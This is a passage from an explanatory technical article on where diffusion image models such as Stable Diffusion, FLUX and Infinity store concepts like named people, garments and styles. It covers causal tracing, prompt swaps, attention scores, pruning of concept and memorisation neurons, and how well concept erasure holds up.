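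CLIP scores measure only roughly who is in a picture. Elsewhere in the study, the unmodified model's pictures of the US president scored 0.28 against a caption for Donald Trump and only slightly lower, 0.22, against one for Joe Biden. With the raincoat prompt, the corrupted picture might lack Einstein but still show a yellow raincoat, and so match much of the caption.

To decide which layers counted as causal, Basu and colleagues asked people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts for each kind of attribute. They averaged the CLIP scores for each layer that passed and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions. Using the lowest average makes it easier for many layers to qualify.

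The full set included 168 captions about objects (such as a dog on a beach), 560 about artistic styles and 560 about colours, as well as captions about actions. None asked for a named person. Layers that could restore an attribute were spread throughout the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and differed between attributes. Of these attributes, the first self-attention layer could restore only style, and the cross-attention layer in the middle block could restore only action. The other cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect, given that the prompt's tokens reach the image through them.

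One of their further experiments suggests why. They added noise to the vectors of the entire prompt, not just the subject, and restoring certain layers still brought back something close to the original picture. The noised text could hardly have supplied the content, so the copied activations must have contained much of the picture already computed in the clean run. This supports the earlier warning that a restored layer may only pass on a face that other layers produced.

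### A single state in the text encoder

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Basu and colleagues restored one layer at one token at a time, and only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token brought the attribute back. If the experimenter had corrupted Einstein's name in the raincoat prompt, that token would be the last token of "Einstein". Tokens in CLIP's encoder take in information only from earlier tokens, so this is the first place where "Albert" and "Einstein" can combine into one name.

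The same layer was causal for objects, styles, colours and actions. By this test, the name and the garment would share a layer and differ only in which token carries them. This difference is only a position in the sentence, and the U-Net still has to turn the name into a face.

Basu and colleagues then used this state to edit the model. The layer has an output matrix $W$, with original value $W'$, and they changed it so that the old name would produce what a replacement phrase used to produce:

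$$\min_W\ \sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the old name in caption $i$, $v_i$ is the output wanted instead, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the matrix closer to its original value $W'$. In one dimension, with $W'=1$, $k=1$, $v=0$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the solution is $W=0.1/1.1\approx0.09$, so the output for the old name falls from 1 to about 0.09. Computing the edit takes less than a second. After an edit that changed the president from Trump to Biden, the score for Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit at the other 11 self-attention layers changed nothing.

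### Where the method stopped working

In 2024, Basu and colleagues repeated the tracing on newer models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also had a single causal state in its text encoder, but they found none in Stable Diffusion XL or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that such a state arises only when a CLIP encoder is the model's sole text encoder.

The models' designs suggest reasons for this. Stable Diffusion XL has two text encoders, so when a state is restored in one, the other may still supply corrupted vectors. In T5, tokens after the subject also carry information about it. If several tokens each hold part of the information the image network needs, restoring only one will not be enough.

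The U-Nets differed too. Causal layers were common in the smaller Stable Diffusion models but made up only about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL, and DeepFloyd had no layer with a strong effect. Because results varied this much between models, the method is hard to use as a general way to find locations, so Basu and colleagues tried a different intervention.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

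Their new method, LocoGen, was the prompt swap described earlier. To locate Van Gogh's style, they sent "a house in the style of Van Gogh" to most of the cross-attention layers and a prompt asking only for a painting to a small group of neighbouring layers. If the style disappeared from the image, that group controlled it.

With $M$ cross-attention layers, there are $M-m+1$ groups of $m$ adjacent layers to test. The search starts with small groups and increases $m$ until the average CLIP score for one group meets a threshold. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search short, but it would miss two distant layers that work together.

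For objects and styles, this is a removal test. The test for office-holders worked in the opposite direction. Most layers received "President of the United States", the chosen group of layers received "Joe Biden", and the test succeeded if Biden appeared. The table gives the controlling layers.

| Model | Objects | Styles | Office-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 6–7 |
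| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 7–9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15–19 | 45–47 | from 45 |

Five people compared original and altered pictures for 132 pairs, and their judgements confirmed the change in about 93% of cases.

For a person and a garment, the useful comparison is between office-holders and objects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same two layers controlled both, so a swap could not separate them by layer. In Stable Diffusion XL, the layers that controlled office-holders were far from those that controlled objects. Whether people and objects enter at different layers may therefore depend on the model. The prompts also identified people by office rather than by name, and none combined a person with a garment.

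OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that the locations depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the locations may have carried over from the original model. DeepFloyd, whose controlling layers change with the prompt, was again an exception.

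### Why the two maps disagree

Causal tracing showed effects throughout Stable Diffusion's U-Net but few in cross-attention, while prompt swaps showed that two or three cross-attention layers controlled the result. Both findings can be right because the experiments change different things.

| | Causal tracing | Prompt swap |
|---|---|---|
| Text that most layers receive | Corrupted | Original |
| What the experimenter changes | One layer's output | The text given to a few neighbouring layers |
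| Layers tested | All kinds | Cross-attention only |
| Meaning of a positive result | This output is enough to bring the concept back | The concept's words must enter here or, for office-holders, a new name entering here is enough |

Suppose a model must receive Einstein's name at both layer 6 and layer 7 to produce his face, and a later self-attention layer then spreads the finished face across the picture. Restoring layer 6 alone would do little, because layer 7 would still receive corrupted text. Restoring the self-attention layer would bring the face back, so causal tracing would pick out that layer and miss layers 6 and 7. Swapping the prompt at layers 6 and 7 would remove the face, but this method can't test the self-attention layer, which has no text input to swap.

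Basu and colleagues say that tracing measures an indirect effect and that their swaps measure a direct effect. "Direct" is a little misleading, since a swap also affects the picture through every later layer. It is clearer to say that swaps find where the network takes in a word, and tracing finds where it carries enough of the result to rebuild the picture.

Neither map necessarily shows where to edit. Hase and colleagues had already made this point about language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit when replacing one stored fact with another. They also tried variants such as erasing or amplifying a fact. In one, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

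In image models, finding the layer that controls an output sometimes shows where to edit, but not always. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, edits worked at the layer that tracing identified and failed at the others. In DeepFloyd, prompt swaps found controlling layers, but editing the weights there worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder, because their edit changed only how the subject's last token was treated.

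These early experiments were important, but the U-Nets they used are now old. Trying every group of blocks in a newer transformer is slow, so later researchers usually rank blocks by a score from the attention calculation, then check the ranking with prompt swaps.

### Scoring what a word contributes

The usual score is the attention contribution, which Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, applied to three transformer models. For image position $i$ and text token $j$ in a given layer, it is

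$$c_{ij}=\left\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{ij}^{h}\,v_j^{h}\,W_o^{h}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the token's value vector, and $W_o^h$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an addition to the image activation. The double bars give the length of the resulting vector, so the score measures how much one word adds at one position.

As an example, we can treat the invented attention layer from the first section as a single head and leave out $W_o$. At the chest, "Einstein" has weight 0.09 and value (10, 0), so it contributes 0.9. "Raincoat" has weight 0.67 and value (2, 6), so it contributes about 4.2. At the face, the weights are reversed, so "Einstein" contributes about 6.7 and "raincoat" about 0.6. Averaging over the two positions gives 3.8 for "Einstein" and 2.4 for "raincoat". Zarei and colleagues average over all image positions, prompts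 and random seeds, then rank the blocks by their scores for the concept's tokens.

A large contribution from the word may not be useful, because later layers might ignore the vector it adds, or the vector might encode only that a man is present. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines what one transformer block adds at each of 4,096 image positions while the model draws attributes such as curly hair or a smile. Replacing the block's whole contribution removed the attribute, which shows that the block mattered. But the positions with the largest additions depended on the image content and the seed, not on the attribute, and one position near a corner was extreme in every case inspected. The study therefore discards the 1% of positions with the largest additions before fitting its steering method. Attention contribution counts only what comes from chosen words, rather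 than everything the block adds, so it may have less of this problem, but a ranking by size still needs a causal check.

### Named people in diffusion transformers

Zarei and colleagues made that check with pairs of prompts. One prompt contains the concept, as in "Albert Einstein walking in the street", and the other replaces the concept with a general phrase such as "a person". The model runs on the first prompt, but the top-ranked blocks receive text from the second. If Einstein disappears from the image, those blocks were necessary for drawing him from his name.

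In PixArt-α, which has ordinary cross-attention, the swap works as it does in a U-Net. In FLUX, the text vectors change as they pass through the blocks, so the researchers ran the model on both prompts and copied the neutral run's text vectors into the chosen blocks. By then, those vectors also contain information from the neutral run's image, so the swap can introduce traces of another person's picture as well as another word.

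One of the six categories in their dataset is celebrities. It covers 30 people, each with 20 prompts for ranking the blocks and 25 for testing. One prompt puts Barack Obama in "a casual streetwear outfit", which is close in form to the raincoat prompt. The test measured whether the celebrity still appeared, and the researchers do not report what happened to the clothes.

Zarei and colleagues asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether each concept appeared in the altered pictures. In FLUX, swapping the top blocks reduced recognition much more for celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters than for animals. They conclude that knowledge of animals is spread more widely through the model. Alternatively, famous faces may be easier to spoil. A small change to the eyes and mouth can make Einstein unrecognisable, while a giraffe can be recognised even when badly drawn. Scoring how recognisable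 each concept remains after equal amounts of general damage would help to separate these explanations.

The location of the high-scoring blocks also varied by model, with SANA's in a narrow part of the network and PixArt-α's more scattered. In PixArt-α, swapping four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the artistic styles tested, but removing Van Gogh's took around 12. When GPT-4o was given the artists grouped by number of blocks, it described the simple and abstract styles as needing fewer. This is weak evidence, because a language model can easily produce a plausible pattern from a list of names.

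To see how good the ranking was, the researchers compared it with a search through every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α.

| Six blocks chosen by | Fall in CLIP score | Fall in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all consecutive groups | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking achieved about 85% of the effect of the search and was roughly 28 times faster. But it could include any six blocks, consecutive or not, so a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the search. Attention contribution is a good way to find blocks that matter quickly, but it doesn't reliably find the ones that matter most. It also doesn't show how many blocks a concept needs, so the researchers still had to make swaps to find out.

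Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking to choose which weights to retrain. Retraining five blocks of PixArt-α removed artists' styles about as well as retraining all 28, and it did less harm to other concepts. Addressing the objection from Hase and colleagues would also require retraining five lower-ranked blocks to see whether that worked just as well.

### Layer, scale and position in autoregressive models

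In 2026, Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to models such as Infinity, which build a picture from coarse maps to fine ones. They scored every combination of layer, scale and image position. For a concept whose tokens form the set $I$, the score at layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and position $p$ is

$$S_{\ell,s,p}=\left\lVert\Big[\sum_{j\in I}a_{pj}^{1}v_j^{1};\ \dots;\ \sum_{j\in I}a_{pj}^{H}v_j^{H}\Big]\right\rVert_2$$

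The semicolons mean that the heads' results are joined end to end in one vector instead of being added together. If one head supplies $(3,0)$ and another $(-3,0)$, and the output matrices leave both unchanged, the sum is zero and the formula used by Zarei and colleagues gives no contribution. Joined end to end, the two vectors have length $\sqrt{18}\approx4.2$. The autoregressive score therefore measures how much the heads take from the words, including anything that cancels out before it reaches the image.

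Their dataset covers 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including 120 celebrities with 5,400 prompts. As before, the researchers paired every prompt with a neutral one. For example, they paired "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" with "a person walking in a snowy forest", and they also replaced celebrities with "a person". They averaged the scores over each concept's prompts, then used the neutral text for the top 5% of combinations and the original text for the rest.

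They compared this with swaps at the lowest-scoring 5% and at a random 5%, using 500 prompts from the dataset. The table shows Infinity's CLIP scores for the concept and for the rest of the scene.

| Where the text was neutral | Concept | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The top combinations reduced the concept's score by 0.099 and left the background almost unchanged, which is strong evidence that the ranking finds places where the concept's words matter. It is unclear why inserting the neutral prompt at random places should damage the forest, since that prompt describes the same snowy forest. Mixing two prompts may degrade the whole image. If so, some of the drop in the concept's score under random swaps comes from poorer images, and the random row is an imperfect baseline.

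Jiang and colleagues don't give separate scores for celebrities, so the results for people are part of averages over many kinds of concept. The nearest individual case is Batman. His top 5% of combinations overlapped by 91% across random seeds and by 86% across prompts, but by only 4% with the top 5% for other concepts. (Overlap is the number of combinations in both sets divided by the number in at least one.) Two random selections of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, so Batman's overlap with other concepts was little more than chance would predict.

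The count may hide routes that a person and a garment share, even though the low overlap suggests the two can be separated. In a test of where the swaps took effect, 94.7% of the intercepted concept signal was in the first two, coarsest scales. Those scales have very few positions, so most of the top 5% probably lies at finer scales that carry little of the signal. Two concepts could therefore share every important early position and still have a low overall overlap. Weighting the overlap by how much each combination matters would be more informative.

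In a related experiment, the researchers retrained only selected parts of Infinity to stop it drawing nudity, then counted nudity detections on a standard set of prompts. The original model produced 211. Selecting those parts by scale alone cut this to 159, by layer alone to 96, by both to 87, and by layer, scale and position to 75. At least for this concept, selecting the parts more precisely improved the edit.

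The passage most relevant to the raincoat prompt is in their discussion of limitations, where they expect highly correlated concepts to share routes. This would make fully separate locations difficult to find for prompts that combine many things. Their paired prompts change one concept at a time, so testing Einstein and the coat would take two swaps, one to "a man wearing a yellow raincoat" and one to "Albert Einstein wearing a coat". Each swap would be followed by scoring both the face and the garment.

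### Maps of the canvas

Attention weights can also produce a picture of their own: a heat map that lights up the sleeves and hood for "raincoat" and the head for "Einstein". The best-known method is DAAM, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, developed for Stable Diffusion. It enlarges each layer's attention map to the size of the picture and combines the maps over U-Net blocks, heads and denoising steps, as *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) describes. For word $j$ and canvas position $p$, with $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $T$ steps, the averaged form is

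$$D_j(p)=\frac{1}{LHT}\sum_{\ell,h,t}a_{pj}^{\ell,h,t}$$

The map preserves position on the canvas but averages over the network. If "raincoat" has a weight of 0.8 at the chest in one layer and 0.2 in another, the map shows 0.5, and it would show the same value if the two layers were swapped. So a sharp map of the coat can't show which layer was responsible.

*Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes head relevance vectors, which instead average over the canvas and keep the heads separate, so they show which heads respond most to concepts such as colours or animals. These vectors point to components, but a head can respond strongly to a word without being necessary for drawing it. *DreamReader* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, accordingly separates finding where a word appears in the image from testing components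 by patching.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes these maps as a useful signal of how the text's influence is distributed, not as true object masks. Tang and colleagues found that the maps for descriptive adjectives spread too broadly, so a map for "yellow" could well cover both the street and the coat.

Newer models allow sharper maps. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) adds tokens for words such as "dragon" or "sky" to FLUX.1 schnell. These tokens pass through the same weights as the prompt and take in information from the image without affecting it. The method then maps each concept by comparing its token's attention output with that of each image patch.

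To test this, the researchers encoded real photographs, added some noise and passed them through the model. On a standard set of photographs with marked objects, the predicted and true outlines overlapped by 71%, compared with 65% for DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL and 60% for FLUX's own cross-attention. In photographs with several kinds of object, the method assigned 87% of pixels to the right kind, compared with 63% for DAAM.

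These outlines show that FLUX's activations distinguish a coat from the things around it. But Helbling and colleagues designed the extra tokens so that they cannot affect the picture, and the method can also outline a coat in a photograph that the model didn't generate. Its maps are therefore evidence about what can be read at each patch, much like a probe's output. They don't show which components would produce the coat from a prompt. The later layers gave the best outlines, but earlier layers could still be responsible for producing a coat.

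### Switching the prompt partway through

The swaps described so far change the prompt in some layers for the whole run. Sammani and colleagues changed it in every layer, but only from a chosen step onward. For example, the model might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and continue with "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a small vision-language model to check whether the final picture showed an old person.

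They repeated this for each possible switching point with 100 random seeds, after discarding seeds that produced the concept even when the prompt didn't include it. The resulting curve shows how often a concept still appears in the image when the model first receives it at a given time. Time runs from 1, pure noise, to 0, the finished image. Let $\tau_{50}$ be the latest time at which at least half of the insertions succeed. A high $\tau_{50}$ means that the model must receive the concept early.

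The study covered five models and about 800 combinations of concept and setting, including clothes, accessories, age and gender, but no named people. For accessories, such as glasses, the results were:

| Model | Half succeed until | 70% succeed until |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Stable Diffusion XL ran for 40 steps, and it still added glasses half the time when the prompt didn't mention them until about 24 steps were complete. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, physical traits had to be added to the prompt earlier than accessories, with $\tau_{50}$ at 0.69. If a famous face behaves like a physical trait and a raincoat like an accessory, Einstein would have to be in the prompt before the coat, but this is only an extrapolation. The early timing of colour mentioned above comes from tests on tables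 rather than clothes.

The setting can change these times for the same garment. In Stable Diffusion XL, surgical scrubs could be added to the prompt later when the person was in a hospital than on a street, while a suit could be added later on a street. Sammani and colleagues found that other unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also had to be in the prompt especially early. An unfinished picture of a hospital worker may already contain something close to scrubs, whereas turning street clothes into scrubs takes a larger change. By the same reasoning, a yellow raincoat might be easier to add late to a man in the rain than to a man at a blackboard.

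They also inserted two concepts together. For a coat and snowy weather, each concept's curve stayed close to its curve when inserted alone. For a woman and a sketch style, both concepts could be inserted later together than either could alone. So the timing of one concept sometimes depends on another.

Late changes also leave more of the original picture intact. When the researchers used the method for editing, they measured how similar the edited picture was to the original and how closely the change in the picture matched the change in wording.

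| Switching point (share of insertions that succeed) | Similarity to the original | Match with the requested change |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| 70% | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.768 | 0.196 |

Switching early to "wearing a yellow raincoat" would thus be more likely to produce the coat, but also more likely to change the man.

An insertion curve shows how long the prompt can still change the result. It doesn't locate a component, because every step uses the same weights, and its end need not mark the moment when the model settles the concept. Sammani and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, removing a concept that was in the prompt at the start. Removal generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did, so there may be a stretch of steps in which changing the prompt can still add a raincoat but can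 no longer remove one. They suggest that starting with the concept primes the model toward it. Removal may also fail earlier for a simpler reason: "a photo of a person" accurately describes a person in a coat, so the new prompt doesn't steer the model away from a coat that has begun to form.

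## Removing parts: concept neurons, component scores and pruning

Prompt swaps leave the model's weights as they were. A more drastic experiment removes some of the weights and checks what the model can no longer draw. To test whether certain weights are necessary for Einstein, a researcher would:

1. score every weight for how much it contributes to pictures of Einstein,
2. set the highest-scoring weights to zero,
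3. count how often a classifier still recognises him when the prompt names him, and
4. make the same count for other people, objects and styles.

Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net has 860 million weights, too many to remove one at a time, so the scores are needed. The count for other concepts is a test of whether the removal is specific to Einstein, since zeroing every weight would also stop the model from drawing him. As in amnesic probing, the baseline is removing the same number of randomly chosen weights.

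### Weights that hold a subject back

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) was an early search for the weights behind a single subject in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It calls them "concept neurons", though they are individual weights in the key and value matrices of attention layers. The researchers started with usually three to five photographs of one subject, such as somebody's cat, and gave it a made-up name, V*. They then defined a loss $L$ that is low when the model can reconstruct the photographs from the prompt "a V* cat" and can still draw ordinary cats.

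Setting a weight $\theta$ to zero changes this loss by about $-\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, so removing the weight should help when

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}>0$$

For example, if $\theta=-0.4$ and the rate of change is −0.5, the product is 0.2, so removing the weight should lower the loss by about 0.2. Because the rate changes as the weight shrinks, Liu and colleagues recalculated the product at several smaller values of the weight and added the results. They selected the weights whose total exceeded a threshold, on average about 1.3% of those in the attention layers.

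Setting these weights to zero made the cat appear in the pictures, so the weights had been preventing the model from drawing this particular cat. This result is the opposite of what a necessity test requires, which is that removing the weights makes the subject disappear.

Before the experiment, the model had no known link between the name V* and the cat. The information about the cat's appearance came from the photographs used to choose which weights to delete. The list of deleted weights takes up about 1.4 megabytes, more than many compressed photographs. So the experiment shows that deleting weights can add a new subject to a model, but it doesn't show where a model stores information about a person it learned in training. Einstein's case is different because the model learned his face and name in training.

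Liu and colleagues also combined subjects by zeroing the set of weights they had found for each one. Zeroing the sets for a cat and a wooden pot produced pictures of the two together. With a further round of selection, they could generate up to four subjects at once, such as a woman, earrings, sunglasses and a lake. This is close to generating a person wearing a garment, although the accessories, like the woman, came from supplied photographs. Similarity to the photographs averaged 0.725 for single subjects and 0.653 for groups of four.

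In one layer, the sets for the cat and the pot had only 2.4% of their weights in common, but small sets rarely overlap much. Two random sets that each covered 1.3% of the layer would share about 0.7%. Liu and colleagues also searched for both subjects at once instead of joining two sets. The result had only 53% of its weights in common with the joined set but worked about as well, so quite different deletions can produce the same two subjects.

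### Scoring every weight

Nguyen and colleagues used similar arithmetic for concepts that the model already knows. Let $J(c,w)$ measure how strongly a model with weights $w$ expresses the concept $c$, and let $\tilde w$ be the same weights after a set $S$ has gone to zero. The loss from removing the set is approximately

$$J(c,w)-J(c,\tilde w)\approx\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

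Each term is the score of one weight. A weight of 0.5 with a rate of change of 0.4 scores 0.2, so removing it should lower $J$ by 0.2. A weight of −0.5 with the same rate scores −0.2, so removing it should raise $J$. Nguyen and colleagues call the two kinds positive and negative components.

They could have estimated the scores by removing random groups of weights many times and fitting a line to the results. But earlier researchers needed 100,000 such trials to explain a single prediction of an image classifier, and a diffusion model takes many steps to make each image. With the formula, scoring and removing the weights for one object took about a minute.

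To erase a concept, they defined $J$ as the squared difference between the noise estimate for the concept's prompt and the estimate for a base prompt, such as an empty one. The base prompt would matter for Einstein. Compared with an empty prompt, "Albert Einstein" adds a man, an old face and perhaps a jacket, so high-scoring weights could relate to any of these. If the base prompt were "an elderly man with white hair", the scores would reflect more of what is specific to him.

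The parachute result described earlier came from removing weights in the MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues also tried other kinds of layer, and these are the averages for ten objects:

| Where they removed weights | Erased object still recognised | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| MLPs | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
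| Residual layers | 19.0% | 20.9% |

The MLPs were the only layers where removal eliminated the object and spared most of the rest. In the residual layers, it damaged everything about equally. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights outside the MLPs tend to serve many concepts at once. This is compatible with the prompt swaps, in which a few cross-attention layers controlled what the model drew. All the words of the prompt pass through cross-attention, so a layer there can determine whether the model draws a parachute without having any weights used only for parachutes.

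Removing negative components strengthened concepts. A classifier recognised only 7.2% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of cassette players before the removal and 27.6% after it. For the four other objects tested, recognition rose from between 69% and 80% to more than 93%, while recognition of the remaining objects fell by at most four percentage points.

For this experiment, $J$ was the negative of the model's training loss on five photographs of the object, so a negative component meets essentially the same condition as Liu and colleagues' concept neuron. Both teams deleted weights that hindered the model from generating a subject, Liu and colleagues to introduce an unfamiliar cat and Nguyen and colleagues to improve objects that the model already knew.

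### When the scores do not add up

The formula scores each weight as if all the others stayed in place. Suppose $J=4ab+3c$ and the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1, so $J=7$.

| Weights removed | Loss predicted from the scores | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4 | 4 |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 |
| $c$ | 3 | 3 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 8 | 4 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 7 | 7 |

Since $a$ and $b$ contribute only together, removing $b$ has no further effect once $a$ is gone. A researcher who can remove two weights and trusts the scores will choose $a$ and $b$, although removing $a$ and $c$ would do far more damage. Recalculating the scores after removing $a$ would prevent this mistake, because $b$ would then score zero. Backups cause the opposite error, in which parts that matter score zero, as in the two-part network described earlier.

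The formula's predictions correlated well with the measured changes in the trials described earlier, but those trials used random groups of weights. A small random group will seldom contain both $a$ and $b$, whereas a group of the highest-scoring weights is likely to contain such pairs. The formula may therefore be less accurate for the weights that researchers remove.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the negative components by a constant instead of removing the positive ones.

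| Change to the weights | Target object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Negative components × 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Negative components × 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Negative components × 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Positive components × 0 | 1.6% | 70.4% |

According to the linear formula, multiplying by 1.5 should change $J$ half as much as multiplying by 2. Recognition did not follow that pattern at all, since it was unchanged at 1.5 and collapsed at 2. (Some of the abruptness may come from the classifier, which can change its answer suddenly while $J$ changes smoothly.)

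Doubling the negative components also had almost the same effect as zeroing the positive ones. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might have concluded that the object was located in the weights that experiment changed.

### Copies of training images

Some of the strongest claims about location concern memorised training images. *Finding NeMo* searches for the neurons responsible for these images in the cross-attention value layers of the down and middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net. When a prompt has a memorised image, the first denoising step is similar whatever the starting noise, so the paper uses this similarity as a quick measure of copying.

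The search, called NeMo, has two stages. The researchers first switched off neurons whose activations for the prompt were at least five standard deviations from normal, and lowered that threshold until the copying stopped. They then switched neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, and left on any that did not bring the copy back.

For exact copies, a median of four neurons remained on the list. Five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of these images, and 28 prompts depended on a single neuron. Switching off the listed neurons lowered the median similarity to the original image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The new pictures still matched their prompts, and general image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off.

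This is good evidence that the neurons were necessary for copying from those prompts. But the second stage drops every neuron that the researchers can safely switch back on. Four is therefore the number needed to interrupt the copying, and many more may take part in it. The median after the first stage alone was 26.5. The researchers describe the neurons as a trigger and think other parts of the U-Net carry out the copying.

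Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, proposed a different location, in the second layer of each MLP. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, which gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert Z_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert Z_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the activations it multiplies. A weight of −0.5 with activations of size 4 scores 2. Chavhan and colleagues took memorised prompts in groups of ten and, for each group, selected the weights that scored in the top 1% of their row and higher than they did with an empty prompt. They found that removing the weights selected for one group also reduced copying for memorised prompts outside it.

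Wanda scores measure the size of a weight's contribution, not its effect on the picture. The comparison with an empty prompt is also weak, because an ordinary caption might raise the scores of many of the same weights. The overlap between groups would be more convincing if captions of images the model had not memorised led to a different selection of weights.

After either kind of pruning, Kowalczuk and colleagues could still retrieve most of the memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by using inputs other than the original captions. They found the same in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They counted an image as retrieved if at least one of ten attempts was close enough to the original.

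| Model and pruning method | Reproduced from captions | Reproduced from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The same test retrieved none of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had not memorised, so the inputs were not simply supplying the pictures.

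Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared different inputs that produce the same image in the unpruned model. As described earlier, the activations differed about as much as they do for different memorised images. In most layers, the sets of weights that Wanda selected for two such inputs shared less than 60% of their combined weights.

NeMo's selections looked more consistent, with more than 80% in common in every layer but the first, partly because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the researchers counted two empty selections as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, agreement was about 60%. With both methods, the selections for different inputs for the same image agreed about as much as those for captions of different images, so the selected weights did not identify the image.

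A difference in method may explain the apparent conflict with the high overlap that Chavhan and colleagues reported. They pooled ten or more prompts before selecting weights, which could average out differences between prompts, whereas Kowalczuk and colleagues made a selection for each input.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not local. Their results are strong evidence against the two proposed locations but weaker evidence against any other small set of weights, because both methods score weights by their activations and a different search might find one. When they retrained the whole model against many inputs, only 2% of the images remained retrievable in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in 2.0. Training only a small set of added weights did not work. This fits their view, but retraining the whole model would also succeed if the images were stored in one place.

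### From a memorised image to a named person

A memorised image is a much narrower target than a concept, since only a near-copy counts. Removing a memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, whereas removing Einstein should stop it from drawing him at all. Methods built to remove concepts can therefore fail on memorised images. Kowalczuk and colleagues could still retrieve 98% of the memorised images after applying one such method and 97% after applying another.

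We can learn little about a person from the figure of four neurons, because NeMo's exact copies come from captions that produce the same picture regardless of the starting noise. A prompt for Einstein normally gives a new picture each time.

The need to test several routes carries over. If Einstein disappears from pictures for "Albert Einstein", a researcher should also test the altered model with a description, such as "the physicist who developed relativity", and with a picture of him that the original model has half finished. The prompts used to select the weights should vary too. If "Einstein at a blackboard" and "a portrait of Einstein" led to largely different weights, and removing either set kept him out of pictures only for the prompt used to select it, neither set would be his location in the model.

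### What erasing a concept establishes

Developers erase concepts from image models to block explicit pictures, copyrighted characters and unauthorised portraits. Most of their methods retrain weights instead of deleting them, but the results are still relevant to where a model stores a concept. Lu and colleagues distinguish between making the model avoid a concept, by changing what the prompt leads it to draw, and destroying its ability to draw that concept. Pictures made from ordinary prompts can't show which has happened, because the edited model draws something else in either case.

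The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object or style, and the same share for unrelated concepts. In the third column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the remaining 40.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by a search | Half-started picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
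| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

ESD-x retrains only cross-attention, while ESD-u, a version of the same method, retrains the U-Net more generally. With ordinary prompts, they appear almost equally successful at erasing the concept, and they do similar damage to unrelated concepts. But a search for other inputs recovered the concept about twice as often after ESD-x as after ESD-u. This suggests, as the UCE results did, that much of what the model needs to draw the concept lies outside cross-attention.

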